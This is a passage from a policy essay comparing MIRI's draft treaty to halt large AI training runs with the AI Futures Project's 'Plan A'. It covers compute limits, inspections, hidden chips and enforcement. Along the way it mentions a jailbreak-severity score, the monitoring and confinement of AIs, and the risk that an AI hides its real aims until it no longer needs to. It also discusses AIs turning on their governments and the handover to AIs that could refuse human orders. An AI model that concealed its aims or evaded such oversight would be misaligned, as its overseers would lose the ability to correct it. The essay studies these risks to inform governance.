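That is about 30 times a limit of 10^24 FLOP, and the site would look almost the same from outside. To detect the violation, inspectors would need to know something about the work running on the chips, which involves customers' data, the company's methods and perhaps military planning.

Nuclear inspectors faced a milder version of this problem. Vaynman and Volpe found that West German officials feared industrial espionage but worried only about nuclear secrets. The officials also saw that inspections could convince Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

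Chemical weapons are a more hopeful precedent. Chemicals are used throughout the economy, and it is hard to tell a weapons plant from a civilian one, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 provides for intrusive inspections. Chemical companies pressed for limits on what inspectors could see, and governments found a compromise. Widespread civilian use therefore doesn't rule out inspection. But it helped that armies kept chemical weapons in specialised units, where an inspector would learn little about the rest of their forces. If armies use AI for intelligence, logistics and targeting, they will have far more to hide. The Pentagon objects to restrictions set by an American supplier, so it seems unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors.

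Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could instead set rules for how they behave with AI and watch for the effects. They admit that states could then respond only after the damage was done. That may be acceptable when a company is hacked, and smallpox teams worked in roughly the same way, moving in after each outbreak. But it would not help if an AI's first serious failure killed everyone.

### No agreed measure of harm

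Governments could compare CFCs by their ozone-depletion potential, but nobody has a common measure for AI harms as different as cyberattacks and job losses. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts AI's risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic effects such as mass unemployment.

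Even within cybersecurity, officials had no agreed threshold in June. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" for this reason. Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a score for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The current proposal has four parts:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools;
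- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily someone else could find it.

This would help companies decide which problems to fix first, but it is a poor basis for a treaty. Unlike a CFC's ozone-depletion potential, the first part of the score depends on what else is available, so a jailbreak would score lower once rival models caught up, even if it could do just as much damage.

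The American government is developing its own measure of when a model becomes dangerous. An executive order of 2 June set up the benchmark, and *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, considers it a sturdy foundation for reviewing models. But the benchmarking process is classified, according to AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, so other countries can't adopt it as a common target. In August the administration finalised a framework for advanced models without publishing it. Two months later, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered.

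An agreement can work without measuring potential harm. The IAEA, for example, uses a threshold of 25 kg of uranium-235 because that is roughly the amount needed to make a bomb. It doesn't have to estimate how many people the bomb would kill. Overseers could set a similar limit on the computation used to train AI, provided they kept lowering it as training became more efficient.

### A ban on size instead of use

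The best answer to the dual-use problem is to regulate AI without regard to its purpose. A ban could cover only very large training runs and leave existing models alone. *Can a technology really be stopped?* argues that most people would barely notice, since they don't own dozens of top-end AI chips. They could go on using today's chatbots, and companies could keep developing self-driving cars. Yudkowsky and Soares would also allow exceptions for medical AI that avoided "dangerous generality". They suggest building off switches into chips and preparing large data centres for emergency shutdown, though they say this wouldn't be enough by itself because there might be no warning.

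Such a ban would partly move AI out of the dead zone. Inspectors would mostly look for enormous sites and wouldn't have to distinguish an army's model from a hospital's. They would still have to distinguish training from serving customers, while learning as little as possible about everything else on the chips. This is a hard technical problem, but much narrower than judging the purpose of every AI system.

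The ban would inconvenience few people, but it would give up a lot. The next very large model might find new drugs, and governments would have to forgo it for their armies as well as their hospitals. Because people could still download models like GLM-5.3, governments worried about hackers and biological weapons would still need controls on use, with the same false alarms and disputes over where to draw the line as in June 2026.

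## Do today's proposals for AI meet the standard these projects set?

Nobody in power has approved a plan to end the acute risk period, but two groups have written plans detailed enough to test. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI's governance team, would halt the most dangerous AI development, possibly for decades. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the forecasters of the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would have the United States and China slow AI down together, so that superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at every mental task, arrives in 2040 instead of around 2030. Officials could understand most of the treaty before signing it. They could understand Plan A about as well, but only until the mid-2030s, when it would leave the hardest problem to AIs.

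### A treaty with the numbers filled in

Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues, who wrote the treaty, presented a shorter version at a conference in 2026. They would prefer to limit what AIs can do, but nobody can reliably predict an AI's abilities before training it, so the treaty limits the computation used in training.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors, both at the site, must approve it in writing |
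| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The ban starts at about a third of the computation that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. The authors deliberately set the limit below current practice to leave room for algorithms to improve. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what states already had, and made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

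Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them at a declared and monitored site. In 2025 that many chips cost about $500,000, so the rule would affect few private owners. The number 16 comes from a calculation. On generous assumptions, 16 of these chips perform about 1.58 × 10^16 useful operations a second, so

10^22 / (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week

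10^24 / (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years

Someone cheating with 16 unmonitored chips could easily pass the lower threshold but would need a very long time to reach the banned level. Reaching 10^23 FLOP, the treaty's limit for modifying a published model, would take ten weeks, so a small group could probably do it without any inspector noticing.

Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster above the treaty's limit and bring it under monitoring. The authors think inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. The treaty's limit is well below the size they are confident anyone could detect. To find clusters that inspectors might miss, they rely on sales records, interviews with technicians and protection for whistleblowers.

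The treaty would also restrict research on better training methods, since better methods would let a small cluster do the work of a large one. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, few enough for governments to track through interviews and intelligence work. Any training run that needs approval could use only methods on an approved list.

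### What the treaty borrows

Much of the draft comes from older agreements.

| Earlier agreement | What it provided | Counterpart in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, 1968 | States may use nuclear material peacefully if inspectors can check it | States may use AI chips if inspectors can check them |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | No underground nuclear test above 150 kilotons | No training run above 10^24 FLOP |
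| INF treaty on medium-range missiles, 1987 | Inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories and weigh vehicles as they left | Inspectors could measure a data centre's power, heat and network traffic |
| START I, 1991 | States had to keep long-range missiles away from space-launch sites | States should keep AI chips apart from other computers where possible |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | A member can demand an inspection of a suspicious site | The same |

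Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips from members, which would give them a reason to join, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade limits did. Taiwan makes most of the chips, but few governments recognise it as a state. It could accept inspections without being a member, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

The authors say that earlier treaties prove governments can put such measures in place, but don't prove that the measures would stop superintelligence. They also note that the nonproliferation treaty could survive a few new nuclear states, whereas their own treaty has to prevent even one superintelligence.

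### Could an official responsibly sign it?

The overseers would be the governments that negotiate the treaty, above all the United States and China. Their documents would be much more detailed than the nonproliferation treaty, which has eleven short articles. A minister who read MIRI's draft could explain its purpose and why fewer large training runs should reduce the danger. Signs of failure would include a hidden cluster, or small models that kept improving without using more computation. Inspectors would see such improvement early, because they would constantly be approving medium-sized runs.

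The draft does leave one important matter open, as the nonproliferation treaty did. A technical body would decide later how inspectors tell whether chips are training a new AI or just running an old one. The authors suggest connecting chips with slow cables, since training currently requires chips to exchange far more data than running a model does. They also suggest having inspectors rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If the technical body couldn't find a good enough method for a site, the owner would have to switch off the chips there, a fallback that the signatories of 1968 didn't have.

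Correcting mistakes would be faster than under the Montreal Protocol. The head of the technical body could tighten a limit at once, for 30 days. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change. If they deadlocked over a particular training run, it wouldn't go ahead. A deadlock over lowering the limits would do more harm, because the old ones would stay in force while algorithms improved.

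### What could defeat the treaty

One of the draft's assumptions may already be out of date. It lets people keep running existing AIs because, in August 2025, these didn't seem capable of helping much to create superintelligence. The draft warns that if an AI could automate a large part of AI research, governments would have to control how people used it as well as how companies trained new ones, and that this would take more invasive inspections, whose difficulty is unknown. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 saying that these companies were close to fully automating AI research. If the employees are right, a government that signed the draft today would need the more invasive inspections it was meant to avoid.

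Better algorithms also threaten the treaty. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, which is at the low end of current estimates. They worry more about sudden jumps, because a steady trend gives warning. The Transformer alone cut the computation needed more than sevenfold, by one estimate. A new approach to AI that hardly needed specialized chips would make most of the treaty's mechanisms ineffective.

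A state might also run a secret project. The authors admit that leaders could one day have to choose between keeping the treaty, while someone may be secretly building superintelligence, and abandoning it to build their own. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would reduce this danger, because anyone who cheated might then need a decade or more to rebuild. The authors rejected that option as too costly and too unlikely to win support.

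Their own version doesn't have enough support either. They say neither Washington nor Beijing is worried enough to sign, so they also describe a staged approach that starts with transparency and works up to the full treaty.

### Plan A's route to 2040

Plan A is a story told year by year, with more than a dozen supplements on the details. In it, the United States makes only good decisions and every other country acts in its own interest. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The main steps are:

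1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down the existing ones.
2. They move the chips to data centres that each other's inspectors can audit.
3. Companies keep developing AI under a limit on its capabilities, which both governments raise together.
4. In the mid-2030s development pauses at AIs that match the best human experts.
5. Those AIs spend years working on alignment.
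6. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, discusses Plan A's odds in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The authors give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but he thinks the alternatives are worse.

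Kokotajlo sees one similarity to nuclear treaties, in that the leading power restrains itself to get a deal. But a country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on it, while he thinks its AIs more likely than not would under current conditions. That gives each government a selfish reason to hold back. For a closer comparison, he cites the constant contact between American and Soviet officials during the Second World War. This comparison is awkward because the two countries had a common enemy, and their alliance fell apart soon after that enemy's defeat.

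### The chips that stay hidden

Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects governments to find about 98.5% of existing chips. Readers discussing *Additional research for Plan A*, a list of open questions by one of the authors, quote a more careful estimate from a supplement. The authors are 80% confident that if China started hiding chips a year before the deal and did it well, it could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence of cheating.

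The percentage sounds reassuring, but the median estimate is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. If each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for 90 days, they could complete

1.5 × 10^6 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 5 × 10^27 FLOP

That is nearly 5,000 times the limit in MIRI's treaty. Scher and colleagues argue more generally that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total.

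Using that many chips in secret would be hard, though. With 2022 technology they would draw about two gigawatts, as much as two large nuclear reactors produce, so a government would have to scatter them or use more efficient ones. The estimate also doesn't account for the chance of the project being discovered later. The authors calculate that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach the point where AI research accelerates on its own, but they remain very uncertain, and members of their team had different intuitions about this.

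### A pile of dry tinder

Plan A allows the number of legal chips to grow enormously. Tom Davidson, who commented on a draft, argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that this could make the remedy worse than the disease. He calculates that computing power would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and about 100-fold again by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's estimate, each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build better AIs, about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed, the explosion would therefore be faster by a factor of

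5² = 25 in 2033

5⁴ = 625 in 2040

An explosion that would have lasted a year without the deal would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

Plan A already addresses this. The United States builds its new data centres in a country within China's reach, such as Mongolia, and China builds its own in a country such as Canada. If one side cheats, the other destroys the cheater's data centres. Davidson doubts that anyone would go through with it. A government that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own in return, and by the late 2030s it would also have to destroy the factories and robots its rival could use to rebuild. The fear of retaliation that stops nuclear powers from attacking each other would here stop them from enforcing the deal. The nonproliferation regime already had trouble with enforcement when it caught North Korea cheating, even though acting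 then would have put far less at risk than most of the physical economy.

Davidson suggests holding the number of chips steady at first and letting software improve slowly. The AI Futures Project replies that new algorithms leak to secret projects and chips don't, so it lets the number of chips grow and holds algorithms back. Davidson accepts that leaks are a serious drawback, but points out that governments could easily add chips later if his approach went badly, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy valuable ones. His argument seems the better one for overseers who expect to make mistakes. According to the list of open questions, a version of Plan A based mainly on limiting computing power would also be easier to enforce.

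How much the tinder matters depends on how high the risk would be without the deal. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster can't add much risk. But for someone who puts that likelihood at 10% and expects no explosion without the deal, Plan A could create the danger it is meant to prevent.

### The step that nobody could check in advance

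A president who approved Plan A in 2029 could explain how auditing chips would gain time, but not how anyone would solve alignment, because the AIs would work that out in the late 2030s. Soares compared this kind of plan to a tree, with the important decisions on later branches.

The AI Futures Project knows it can't assume these AIs are trustworthy. Under its plan, people would confine them to secure data centres and monitor their work closely until there is good reason to trust them. But at some point people have to rely on what the AIs tell them about alignment, and then they face the problem of a planner no human can match.

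Kokotajlo argues for taking this step because he thinks human researchers alone probably couldn't solve alignment in a decade, while a billion aligned AIs, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, might do it in a few years. Together they would do 100 billion years of thinking each calendar year, but that wouldn't help much if they all shared a blind spot or some of them were hiding something. Kokotajlo himself warns that an AI might conceal its real aims until it no longer needed to.

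In Alexander's best case, the AIs invent a new kind of AI that people can prove things about mathematically. That would be much safer, though somebody would still have to decide what "aligned" means. A reader asked the authors how their AIs had become wise enough to settle moral questions, such as what counts as torture. One author replied that this may be very difficult and that they wished they had thought about it more carefully.

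*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, finds a related gap between 2033, when companies start training "truthseeking" AIs, and 2037, when lie detectors for AIs become reliable. For those four years, nobody would have a dependable way to tell whether the training had worked, yet voters and politicians would already be relying on AI advisers to tell them which policies will go well.

The handover in 2040 would also be harder to undo than anything the overseers of the historical projects approved. Roosevelt could have stopped paying for the bomb, and the WHO's members could have cut the smallpox budget. AIs that control nuclear missiles are supposed to refuse certain human orders, so a later government that regretted the handover might not be able to reverse it.

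MIRI's treaty avoids this step, but it only provides more time. MIRI would lift the halt after human researchers had built up years of success on alignment problems and broadly agreed on a method. It calls relying on early AIs to do this work "an irresponsible gamble", because AIs strong enough to solve the problem may not be safe.

The two groups therefore disagree about how long an agreement can last. Alexander thinks a halt of 50 years would probably collapse, and cites New START and the nuclear deal with Iran. Other agreements have lasted for decades. The nonproliferation treaty has been in force since 1970 and the Montreal Protocol since 1989. But the nonproliferation treaty let the great powers keep their bombs, and hardly anyone wanted CFCs once there were good substitutes. Under a halt to AI, the strongest states would have to go without something they badly want. Plan A partly shares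 this problem, because it lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, while the tinder that Davidson worries about stays in place.

### Publish the research or restrict it?

MIRI's treaty would restrict dangerous research, while Plan A would make companies publish almost everything about how they train AIs. This openness is meant to speed up safety work, expose reckless companies and remove the reward for racing ahead in secret.

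One critic in the discussion of Plan A's release thinks publication is a fatal mistake. Researchers have usually advanced AI by freely sharing ideas such as the Transformer, and one of them might publish a method that makes superintelligence possible on modest hardware. The authors replied that Plan A does try hard to slow how fast algorithms improve, and that forbidding researchers to discuss certain ideas would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. One author has since agreed that openness wouldn't be enough, so regulators would have to do most of the slowing.

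Another critic doubts that regulators could manage it. He imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about making its AI more pleasant to use. The AI also seems slightly smarter, but the standard tests don't show it. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, and by the time it raises the matter, rivals in Europe and the United States have copied the method. Nobody in this scenario wants a diplomatic crisis over such a small improvement. He would rather dismantle the chip factories, since officials can at least count physical objects. One Plan A author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that it would give a secret project with 100,000 chips a much bigger advantage over everyone else.

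### Critics who doubt the danger or the remedy

Both plans make sense only if superintelligence is coming fairly soon and is extremely dangerous. In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026), who favours rapid technological progress, finds the economic argument in AI 2040 weak even if one accepts its technical forecasts, and he wonders what that means for the policies built on it. During the "slowdown" in AI 2040, the American economy roughly doubles each year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans still have paid work. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that mainstream economists expect growth to stay near 3% a year. Alexander says that if AI brings only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything".

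Scher and colleagues argue, in answer to doubters, that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, which means most put it lower. Their stronger argument is that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. By that reasoning, a 1% risk would also justify strict precautions, though perhaps not a halt lasting decades.

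Other critics accept more of the danger but think Plan A is badly designed. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argues in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that Plan A is only half of a deal. The plan explains in detail how each government would see what the other was doing, but it gives them no procedure for settling disputes about what is allowed. MIRI's draft includes such a procedure, though it consists mostly of two vetoes.

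The policy researcher Séb Krier says that Plan A fixes too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls this a serious misrepresentation and says the opposite is true. That is partly right, because governments would reconsider the limit on capabilities every time they raised it. But Krier's worry applies more to the part of the plan that deals with chips than to the limit, since governments would struggle to give up thousands of valuable data centres if that part proved to be a mistake.

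Some people fear the surveillance more than the AI. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse the power to monitor computers and track researchers, but argue that superintelligence in the hands of a few company executives would be a greater threat to freedom. That will persuade only readers who expect superintelligence. Alexander gives a more practical answer in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. A single H100 costs about $40,000, so rules about such chips wouldn't affect anybody's phone or laptop. This is true as long as dangerous AI needs expensive chips. If algorithms improved until a home computer was enough, governments would have to monitor home computers or give up control. Scher and colleagues think such monitoring would be wrong even if it worked, which is one reason they want to restrict research on algorithms instead.
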